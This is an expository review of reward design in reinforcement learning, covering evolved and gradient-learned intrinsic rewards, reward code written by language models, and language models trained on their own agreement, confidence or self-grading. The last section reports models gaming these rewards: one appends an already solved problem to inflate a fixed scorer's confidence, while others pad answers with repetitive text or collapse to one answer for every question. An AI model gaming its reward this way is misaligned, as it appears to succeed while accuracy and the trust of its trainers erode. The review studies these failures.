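If evolution selects reward functions, something seemingly must supply the standard for selection. In an engineer's search, the engineer supplies it. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched the same eight reward functions for the video game Pong with three different goals. For winning, the search selected a reward for getting the ball past the opponent. For long rallies, it selected one for keeping the ball anywhere except behind the agent's own paddle. For losing, it selected no reward.

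Kanagawa and Doya wrote and tuned the rules of energy, birth and death, though they set no such goal. When they doubled the energy used by resting, nine of ten populations died out, and doubling the energy used by moving wiped out all ten.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution can't be the final answer in nature either. They are responding to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, who criticise three assumptions in the field:

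- Researchers concentrate on environments and have no standard mathematical model of an agent.
- They treat learning as finding a solution and then stopping, when it could be endless adaptation.
- They assume that maximising a reward can express every goal.

Abel and colleagues want to abandon the first two assumptions and treat the third more cautiously. A Markov reward function, whose rewards depend only on the current state and action, can express a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be comparable, even ones as different as a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

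Hamidi and Deacon say that evolution violates completeness, because grass and grasshoppers live in different ways and neither is better. This doesn't seem to count against using reward to describe one agent's goals, because a grasshopper may be able to rank everything that can happen to it even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

Uchibe and Doya's argument about constraints is better. Suppose foraging brings an animal ten meals a day at a 2% risk of meeting a predator, and the animal has to keep its average daily risk to 1%. Its best plan is to forage on half the days. Now replace the constraint with a fixed penalty for each day of foraging. If the penalty is less than the value of ten meals, the animal should forage every day, and if it is more, the animal should never forage. If the two are equal, all plans are equally good. No fixed penalty makes foraging half the time the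 only best plan, so constraints can do something that adding rewards can't. A reward that depended on whether the animal had foraged yesterday could make it alternate, but still wouldn't rank all the other plans as the constraint does.

The regress starts with standard reinforcement learning, which takes the reward as given. Homeostatic theories, which resemble Hull's, derive reward from how far the body is from set points such as its normal temperature, and rely on evolution to explain the set points. But evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how the first of these arose. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that the explanation has to end in thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder.

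Their proposed end point is autogenesis, a theory of how life began that combines two chemical processes. In the first, molecules speed up one another's production. In the second, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Alone, each process would soon use up what it needs and stop. But if the first also produces the molecules for the container, the container keeps the molecules of the first process together, and the two processes can rebuild the whole system after damage. Hamidi and Deacon think such a system acts on its own behalf and can succeed or fail by its own standard. They describe the standard of an agent with an engineer's reward function as "borrowed, not generated", and say adding a curiosity reward doesn't help, because a human designed that too.

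Evolution can explain why animals have the reward functions they have without explaining how there came to be anything for selection to act on. Agents in Kanagawa and Doya's world came to like food because those that didn't left fewer descendants, and this would be true even if nobody knew how the first 50 agents got there. Selection also doesn't need a standard the way an engineer's search does. Some reward functions become more common than others, and we call those the fitter ones. People wrote the rules that make this happen in the simulation, while in nature the rules come from physics and from other organisms.

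Another difficulty with the proposed standard is that Hamidi and Deacon describe an organism's ultimate goal as self-persistence through replication, but persisting and replicating can conflict. A parent in Kanagawa and Doya's world gives up 40% of its energy at each birth, which raises its risk of death. An agent that never had children would keep that energy, but its reward function would disappear when it died. Selection therefore favours the persistence of a lineage, sometimes at the expense of the individual that is supposed to have the goal.

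Hamidi and Deacon have a stronger case that evolution can't make a reward function the agent's *own*, if an agent must build and maintain itself to have its own goals. Even the agents with evolved rewards fail that test, because their energy is just a number in somebody else's program. But one could reject the test, because although physics can explain why a self-repairing container sometimes stops repairing itself, calling this a failure adds a judgement that isn't part of the physical explanation.

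Even if the test is right, such a container is far from having a reward function, since it doesn't learn and has no signal to maximise. Hamidi and Deacon admit that they haven't shown how such a process would start evolution within a brain. They claim only that a minimal agent of this sort is necessary for a theory of human agency, not sufficient.

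## Reward functions learned by gradient during training

Selection and exhaustive search both evaluate a reward function by how well agents with it perform. This is enough to rank two reward functions, but unlike a gradient, it doesn't show which parameters to change or in which direction. Sorg's method used a gradient, but only for agents that plan, where changing the reward changes the very next decision. In a learning agent, changing the reward first changes the policy, which then affects how well the agent performs.

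Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out the gradient for this longer route.

### Two updates and the rule that links them

Their agent has two sets of adjustable numbers, usually the weights of neural networks. One set, θ, fixes the policy. The other, η, fixes an intrinsic reward for each action in each state, where "intrinsic" has the looser sense of anything the agent receives on top of the task reward. After each stretch of experience, the agent updates both:

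θ′ = θ + α∇θ[Jₑ(θ) + λJᵢ(θ, η)]

η′ = η + β∇ηJₑ(θ′)

Jₑ is the policy's expected extrinsic return, Jᵢ is its intrinsic return, λ is the weight on the intrinsic reward, and α and β are step sizes. Gradient ascent adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the extrinsic return and the weighted intrinsic return, and adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase only the extrinsic return of the *updated* policy.

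The extrinsic return doesn't contain η, so η can affect it only by way of θ′. The chain rule of calculus splits this effect into two factors:

∇ηJₑ(θ′) = ∇θ′Jₑ(θ′) · ∇ηθ′

The factor on the right measures how much a slight change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the policy's parameters. The other factor measures how much that change in the parameters would affect the extrinsic reward.

For example, suppose the robot starts in cell 4 of its corridor and each run lasts one step. A step right reaches the charger and earns 1, and a step left earns 0. The robot steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and its intrinsic reward is η for a step right and 0 for a step left. Both θ and η start at 0, and α, β and λ are all 1.

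1. The total reward the robot can expect is p(1 + η). Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + η), which is 0.25, so θ′ = 0.25 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.562.
2. A slightly higher η would have raised θ′ by p(1 − p), or 0.25, for each unit of η.
3. A slightly higher θ′ would raise the expected extrinsic reward at a rate of 0.562 × 0.438, or 0.246.
4. The product is about 0.062, so η′ = 0.062.

On the next update, a step right is worth 1.062 instead of 1, and p rises to 0.625 instead of 0.622. In a problem this simple, the learned reward does no more than a larger step size would. It helps more when the extrinsic reward is delayed, because the intrinsic reward can come immediately.

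The outer update can also stall. If η starts at −3, the robot soon learns to avoid stepping right. As p approaches 0, both slopes shrink towards 0, and η stops rising long before it reaches −1, where stepping right would no longer be a loss. In the Atari experiments, Zheng and colleagues kept the intrinsic reward between −1 and 1 and gave it a weight of at most 0.05, which makes such a stall unlikely.

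Strictly speaking, computing the gradient at θ′ requires new experience with the updated policy. To save time, the method reuses the old experience and corrects for how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take each action than the old one.

### Fifteen games and five simulated bodies

Zheng and colleagues added the method to A2C, a standard learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if high returns follow them. They trained it on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The extrinsic reward was the change in the game score. Agents with the learned reward did better than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them.

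The new method's wins in all 15 games are weaker evidence than they seem because, for each game, Zheng and colleagues reported the best of up to 24 settings for it but used a single setting for plain A2C. If the learned reward made no difference and the 24 settings differed only by luck, the best of them would beat plain A2C in a given game 96% of the time and in all 15 games about 54% of the time. The gains of more than 10% are stronger evidence, although picking the best setting inflates those too.

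They also compared the learned reward with a constant bonus for every step the agent survived. The learned reward did better on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. It again had an advantage in tuning, because they chose the size of the bonus using only two of the games.

The results from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, are more reliable because Zheng and colleagues did not tune the method for each task. The agents had to move five simulated bodies and received the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward improved the performance of PPO, another policy-gradient learner, on four bodies and worsened it on the fifth, Ant.

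In another test on the same bodies, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, and the extrinsic reward was used only to train the intrinsic reward function. Compared with training on the sum of both rewards, performance was about the same on three bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward therefore contained enough information to train a policy on the task.

However, the method accounts for the effect of only one update. In the boxes world, an agent's extrinsic return is 0 whatever it does during the half of its lifetime without food, so the outer gradient is also 0 and the method never learns a reward for opening boxes. The exhaustive search found that reward because it scored whole lifetimes.

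### From one episode to a whole life

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to learning reward functions over whole lifetimes, this time by gradient. An episode is one run, such as one trip to the charger, and a lifetime is many episodes. Each agent starts its lifetime with a random policy and a task drawn from a family of tasks. Only the reward function carries over to the next lifetime, and it is trained to maximise the extrinsic reward from the whole lifetime.

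In one of their test worlds, a room of 25 cells contains objects A, B and C, and an episode ends when the agent touches one. At the start of each life, the objects' rewards are set at random, A's between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5, and they stay the same for 50 episodes. A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that maximizes reward only within the current episode should always choose C, which earns an average of 12.5 over a life. An agent that tries A and C once each and then sticks to the better one earns an average of about 19.2.

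A reward function can encourage this only if it depends on what happened in earlier episodes. Zheng and colleagues therefore used a recurrent neural network as the reward function, because such a network carries information forward from step to step. Its input was the history of the agent's life, including the extrinsic rewards. The agent learned only from the rewards the network produced.

Ideally, the gradient would run through every policy update in a life, but there can be thousands, so Zheng and colleagues cut it off after five. A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function, estimated the extrinsic reward for the rest of the life. This estimate stood in for rewards that had not yet arrived, much as the robot's estimate for cell 4 stood in for the charger.

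They trained reward functions in four settings:

- **Random ABC** is the room with three objects. The learned reward was negative for approaching B. It favoured A and C in the first episodes, and then whichever of them had turned out better. Agents came close to a strategy that Zheng and colleagues had written by hand.
- **Empty Rooms** has four rooms and an invisible goal, which stays in one place for a life of 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and afterwards it favoured returning there. Agents learned faster with it than with the extrinsic reward or a visit-count bonus.
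- **Key-Box** puts the three objects in boxes that open only for an agent with a key. Everything moves between episodes, which makes more than 3 billion possible states. Agents with the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. The learned reward led them to the key first, although the key itself earned nothing.
- **Non-stationary ABC** swaps the rewards of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's usual choice turned negative. This made the agent less set in its habits, and it recovered quickly when the swap came.

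In Empty Rooms, training produced a reward for novelty without anyone writing a formula for it, whereas in the foraging experiment the researchers supplied the exploration bonus themselves. The learned reward also had an advantage over hand-written formulas based on visit counts or prediction errors. It stopped encouraging exploration after agents had found the goal, while agents using those formulas kept exploring.

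When Zheng and colleagues let the reward function depend only on the current step, it performed much worse. Training it to maximise the return of single episodes worsened performance in every setting except Empty Rooms, where a successful search is rewarded within the same episode.

As with the boxes, though, the designers had built worlds in which exploring was worthwhile.

### What to do and how to do it

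A designer who wants agents to benefit from earlier lives could pass on either a reward function or a policy. Zheng and colleagues say that a reward function contains knowledge of *what* an agent should strive for, while a policy contains knowledge of *how* to behave.

If a mechanic reconnects the robot's motors the wrong way round, so that the command for left moves it right, an inherited policy will drive it away from the charger. An inherited reward function is still correct, and the robot can use it to learn the new controls. When the wiring is correct, a robot with the inherited policy can go straight to the charger, while one with only the inherited reward function has to learn the route first.

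Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared their learned reward functions with two ways of passing on policies. RL² trains a recurrent network to adapt its behaviour over a whole life, and MAML finds a starting policy that a few updates can fit to a new task. In the original worlds, both performed well from the first episodes. Overall, RL² did better than the learned reward and MAML did worse. The learned reward eventually reached about the same level as RL².

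They then swapped the left and right moves and the up and down moves in Random ABC. New agents still learned well from the old reward function, but RL² and MAML did poorly. The reward function also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves, and for Q-learners, even though it was trained with a different kind of learner.

Zheng and colleagues explain the result for new actions by saying that the learned reward depends on changes in the agent's state, not on the actions that cause them. The 2018 reward functions scored actions directly, so they would probably have failed this test. Some new actions can still make a reward function fail, as happened with the searched reward mentioned earlier when the agent gained a free action that reset its needs.

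The evidence about changed dynamics is narrow, because the tests changed what the agent's controls did in a small room but not the room's layout or how the objects behaved. The success with Q-learning is consistent with Booth and colleagues' finding that changing the learner almost completely changed their ranking of reward functions. A reward function can remain useful to a new learner without remaining the best one for it, and Zheng and colleagues tested only usefulness.

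The distinction between "what" and "how" is not sharp either. "Try A, then C, then return to the better one" is a plan for learning, and in RL² it would be part of the policy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their method as a version of RL² in which ordinary policy gradient does some of what the network does in RL². The distinction that matters in practice is between the parts a new agent inherits and the parts it learns again.

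### A gradient for the whole learning rule

An outer loop can change more than the reward function. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes one that learned an entire update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Trained on toy problems, the rule transferred to Atari games with some success.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) did this on a far larger scale. Each agent produces a policy and some extra predictions with no assigned meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, takes in these outputs and the agent's rewards, and defines how the agent should change the outputs. Many agents, each in its own environment, share one meta-network, and their performance gives a gradient for improving it. The calculation is the same kind that produced the robot's 0.062.

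They trained one rule on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on those games and two further collections. New agents using the finished rules learned well in games not used in training, and Oh and colleagues report results that match or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, or how random the policy's choices of action would soon be.

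The reward in these systems is still the game's score, but the outer loop changes how the agent learns from it. An intrinsic reward may therefore be less necessary when the learning rule can change, just as a Q-learner with high enough starting estimates did not need a penalty for hunger.

Disco103 did less well in an independent test. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small networks on six tasks, including four Atari games in which the agent received the console's memory instead of images. DQN, an established relative of Q-learning, had the higher average on four tasks and Disco103 on two. The test was hard for Disco103 because the networks and inputs differed from the ones it was trained for. Each average also comes from only five agents, so the results don't refute the earlier findings.

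Gaspard also trained a new rule from scratch on 16 games made of random neural networks. The rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested, including the six tasks above, but scored below DQN on most of them. Training took about 616 hours of graphics-processor time, while Disco103 had taken 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also uses the chain rule, but to improve the policy instead of the reward. It starts several exploratory policies from the same policy and trains each on a different intrinsic reward. It then passes the gradient of the extrinsic reward back through their updates to improve the original policy.

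### Reward functions written by language models

Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the gradient with a language model, GPT-4, that writes reward functions as program code. Their search works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the code of the environment, and writes a batch of reward functions.
2. A new agent trains with each one.
3. A fitness function scores the results.
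4. The language model receives the best reward function, with statistics on how training went, and writes the next batch.

This is the same outer search as in 2009, except that a language model proposes the candidate reward functions. It can start from a sensible one, such as rewarding a robot hand for moving closer to a door handle, rather than working through a fixed list of numbers. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's reward functions reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 environments.

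Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arranged the attempts in a tree, so that the language model could return to earlier ideas and combine them. They compared their method with Eureka and with Revolve, which evolves a population of reward functions. On seven simulated robot tasks, each method could try 80 reward functions. A score of 0 means doing as well as an agent whose reward is the fitness score itself, and 1 means doing as well as one with an expert's reward function. With GPT-4o as the language model, the averages were:

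| Method | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The right-hand column, calculated from the scores for each task, is a fairer summary than the headline averages, which greatly overstate the real improvement over experts. In the cabinet task, the expert's reward function was hardly better than the fitness score, so dividing by the small gap between them produced enormous values. With a weaker language model, GPT-4o-mini, Eureka averaged only 0.63 and RF-Agent 1.70, so the search method mattered more when the candidates were worse.

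These experiments also reproduce the main finding from the thirst world, this time with modern learners. In a task where a four-legged body had to run as fast as possible, agents whose reward was their speed reached 0.14. Agents trained with the expert's reward function reached 6.75, and those trained with RF-Agent's reached 7.10.

Eureka gives the language model numerical feedback, such as the average of each part of the reward. Its successor *RDA* (2026) analyses images of the agent's behaviour to find out where it failed. Another successor, *EvoNav* (2026), mutates and recombines reward code for robots that navigate among people. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a version of Eureka's loop with GPT-6 Astra, limited to four candidates per task so that its training budget matched that of the methods it was compared with.

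Another advantage of written code is that an engineer can read it and notice a reward for the wrong thing, which isn't possible with the weights of a recurrent network. However, the language model gets feedback on a reward function only after an agent has trained with it, whereas the gradient methods adjust the reward during training. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between different ways to learn algorithms from data.

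### What the outer loop costs and what it needs

Differentiating through an agent's updates means taking the gradient of a gradient, and the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate steps. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorganised the calculation and cut memory use more than tenfold in some cases, but running time by at most 25%.

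Cutting the gradient short saves more, but it may make some rewards hard to learn. In Empty Rooms, a life contains up to 2,500 policy updates, and the gradient covers five at a time. The lifetime value function accounts for the later consequences of what the agent does during those five updates. It doesn't directly account for skills that build up in the policy over hundreds of updates, because its input is the agent's history, not the policy's parameters. A reward for childhood play, like the one found in the boxes experiment, may therefore be hard to learn.

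Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, avoided differentiating through the update. Their intrinsic reward is a weighted sum of countable events, such as eating and drinking, and they adjust the weights so that it pushes the policy in the same direction as the extrinsic reward would. In the robot example, this means using the slope before the update, 0.25, instead of the slope after it, 0.246. The shortcut is accurate when the updates are small, but it is at least as short-sighted as the 2018 method.

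In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), the outer objective evaluates the policy that is optimal for the current reward. This suits an agent with enough time to finish learning, but it leaves out the rewards that a short-lived agent earns or misses while learning. Those rewards were the reason for preferring a lifetime objective.

All the gradient methods also require access to the learner's internals, because applying the chain rule requires computing how the reward changes the policy. Eureka's loop and evolution use only the results of learning, so they can work with any learner, but testing each candidate reward function takes a training run or a lifetime. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 512 candidates for their harder tasks and acknowledge that their method does not reduce the training required.

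None of these methods removes the need for an extrinsic signal. Training over many lives helps when the signal is rare, because one life in which the agent happens to receive it can improve the reward function for all later lives, but someone still has to score those lives. The reward functions learned in the 2020 work need the signal even after training. In Random ABC, the reward function can favour the better object only if it receives the extrinsic rewards for A and C in each new life.

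## Language models trained on their own judgement of their answers

Some recent methods try to train language models without the extrinsic signal. The language model is the agent, and its reward comes from its own answers. In Eureka and its successors, by contrast, a language model wrote reward functions for other agents.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one token. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the rule that sets the probabilities.

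To train a model to reason, developers usually use a checker outside the model. For a maths problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with a known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's program on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. This works well, but someone has to supply the known answers or write the tests, and for some questions nobody knows the answer.

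### Four rewards a model can give itself

One substitute for a known answer is the model's own most common answer. The model answers the question many times, and each response y earns

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this majority reward to train models on a test's questions, without the answers, before the models took the test.

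Another reward measures the model's confidence. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the reward is 0 when every pₜ equals U and rises as the model favours some tokens more strongly over others.

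A third reward is for low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and the reward is its average with a minus sign:

r(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

The second sum covers every token j in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
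| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 2.08 |

Finally, the model can grade its own work. It writes an answer, then receives the question and the answer again with instructions to check them:

r(y) = 1 if the model's verdict on y is "True", and 0 otherwise

None of the four formulas uses the correct answer, so training on them can improve a model's answers only if those with more agreement, higher confidence or a better grade tend to be correct more often.

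### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. The first is 17 × 24, which is 408. The second is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, but 10 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 60. A model that counts those 10 twice gets 70.

| Question | Final answer | Responses | Reward from a checker | Majority reward |
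|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 | 408 (right) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 × 24 | Various wrong answers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Divisible by 2 or 5 | 60 (right) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Divisible by 2 or 5 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Divisible by 2 or 5 | Other wrong answers | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the multiplication, the majority reward is as good as a checker. On the other question, it rewards only a mistake.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the majority answer's share of the responses, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that best balances reward and penalty gives the majority answer a new share of

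p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, three such updates have this effect:

| Answer | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| 70 (wrong) | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 60 (right) | 30% | 16% | 7% | 3% |

Real training moves only part of the way at each update. He and colleagues argue that the majority answer's share still approaches 100%, provided that the most common answer never changes and its share rises at every update. These two conditions are not quite enough, since the share could rise at every update but only approach 80%. They call the process sharpening, because it makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often.

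Sharpening can raise a test score without teaching the model anything. The model's average accuracy on the two questions starts at 45% and ends near 50%, because it gains more on the multiplication than it loses on the other question. Sharpening can't raise the average above 50%, because only one of the two majority answers was right.

### Why the scores rise and then fall

He and colleagues compared the majority reward with known answers over a long training run. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition maths problems. At first the majority reward worked as well as or better than known answers on three competition tests. Later the model's scores fell while the majority reward kept rising.

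They then tried five self-generated rewards and varied four training settings for each. Performance eventually fell with nearly every combination. With the most stable one they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had seen the same thing in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the DAPO problems with the majority reward roughly doubled the model's average score on three held-out tests, to about 75% of the final score from training with known answers. The score peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

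A model that always answers "1" earns the full majority reward on every question, because all its responses agree. Sharpening alone doesn't predict this outcome, because a model that became certain of its initial preference on each question would still answer 408 to one and 70 to the other. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question also changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses collapse as a result of this coupling.

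Other rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas. One of the five was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets less than 0.0001, so the model learned to write very short responses. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but a model with an entropy reward could then lower its average entropy by padding its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Scores declined most slowly with self-certainty and the majority reward, though self-certainty also improved them less.

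When He and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with β = 0.005, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates. They suggest that the penalty and the reward conflicted and made training unstable. The penalty may also have been too weak, since by the formula above, a β of 0.005 allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰.

Using fewer questions helped much more. With 128 questions or fewer, the model didn't collapse within 600 updates, while with 512 or more it did. Shafayat and colleagues had suggested that on a small set, the responses to each question soon agree, so they all earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing left to reinforce. By their account, a larger set keeps supplying questions on which the model's responses still differ, and one way the model can make them agree is to give the same answer to every question.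 This makes the majority reward fairly safe for its original use, training on a small test.

Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems. In another experiment, they stabilised training by keeping the original model's majority answers fixed. Zhao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for self-certainty. When a fixed copy of the original model measured confidence, the model in training learned within about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its reward and ruined its accuracy. This didn't happen when the model in training scored itself.

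The two findings are compatible, because a model can learn to write whatever makes a fixed scorer confident but can't change a fixed answer. Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring with the current model prevents such exploitation. That conclusion looks too strong, because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also scored with the current model in *No Free Lunch*, and performance generally started to decline after about 20 updates. They trained three models on self-certainty and two kinds of entropy reward.

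Other remedies use more information. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a second view of the data, so that a model isn't rewarded merely for giving consistent answers to one version of a question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, so that a common wrong answer doesn't automatically win the vote.

### How large the gains are

The gains before a collapse can be large. Zuo and colleagues trained models separately on each of four tests, without the answers, and measured the percentage of single attempts that were right:

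| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The first three tests cover mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. AIME has only 30 questions, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about eight correct answers and Meta's Llama gained fewer than two. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also improved its scores on the others, so it didn't just memorise its majority answers.

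Zhao and colleagues compared rewards more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems and tested it on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500) and on programming (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O):

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
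| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training on the majority reward worked almost as well as training on known answers. Training on self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but better in programming, although the model had not trained on any programming problems. Zhao and colleagues think it did better in programming because self-certainty rewards the whole response, including the reasoning, rather than only the final answer.

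Training on its own confidence raised a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before training, the model mostly wrote repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format, so it probably learned to give answers it could already work out rather than learning arithmetic.

### New ability or sharper old ability?

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-3B. They counted its right answers on MATH-500 separately from whether it wrote them in the required format:

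| | Before training | After 20 updates | After 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer in any format | 291 | 289 | 261 |

(The paper reports 235 right answers after 40 updates, but its categories add up to 261.) A grader that accepts only answers in the right format would show a gain of 28 questions after 20 updates, even though the model got two fewer right. As training went on, the models also used words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, less often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of such words fell by more than a third in 80 updates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first corrects the model's underconfidence and then makes it overconfident.

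He and colleagues also found sharpening when they trained a model with an entropy reward on 25 questions, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Rewards with no useful information can also raise scores. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially with random or incorrect rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested three such rewards: a coin toss, the correct reward with 0 and 1 swapped, and a reward for matching the majority answer when that answer is wrong.

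One explanation is that Qwen's original training data included the test questions and that almost any further training helps the model recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes changes inside the model that fit this account. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards on data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and found that the rewards mainly change the model's entropy. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards led to collapse. This dispute is a reason to give more weight to the results for Llama, which improved less than most of the Qwen models but still gained 15 points on MATH-500.

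The best evidence that training does more than sharpen is that a trained model has scored above the ceiling in the worked example. If training only made a model certain of the majority answers it gave before training, its final score could not exceed the score of those answers. He and colleagues took the majority answer from 1,024 Qwen2.5-Math-7B responses to each question, and these answers scored 50.8%. After training with the majority reward, the model's single responses averaged 68.1%. (They say the test was AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.) The model must therefore have moved from a wrong majority answer to the right one on some questions. Better formatting explains this less easily, because a majority vote among 1,024 responses can give the same answer even if many of them are unusable.

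Zuo and colleagues explain part of the improvement by what they call lucky hits. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, its majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Most responses were wrong in different ways, so they didn't match the majority answer and correctly earned 0. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because if about 13% of the responses were right, a reward of 0 for everything would be correct 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. And when the majority answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong response.

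A better explanation is that learning carries over from one question to another. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six questions for which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model then correctly answered two other questions that it had been getting wrong. In a further test, they chose 32 questions for which the majority answers were almost all wrong, and the model still improved on AIME and AMC. It can't have learned the right answers from those rewards. Presumably it learned something more general about how to answer, such as finishing its reasoning or following its more reliable methods.

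This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Training mostly strengthens the answer the model already preferred on a given question, but across many questions it can make the model better at using what it knows, so that it solves problems it used to get wrong. Whether that counts as new ability depends partly on how the term is defined. A stricter test is whether the trained model solves questions that the original never solved in many attempts. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even models trained with outside checkers don't pass this test in mathematics and programming, although they are more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

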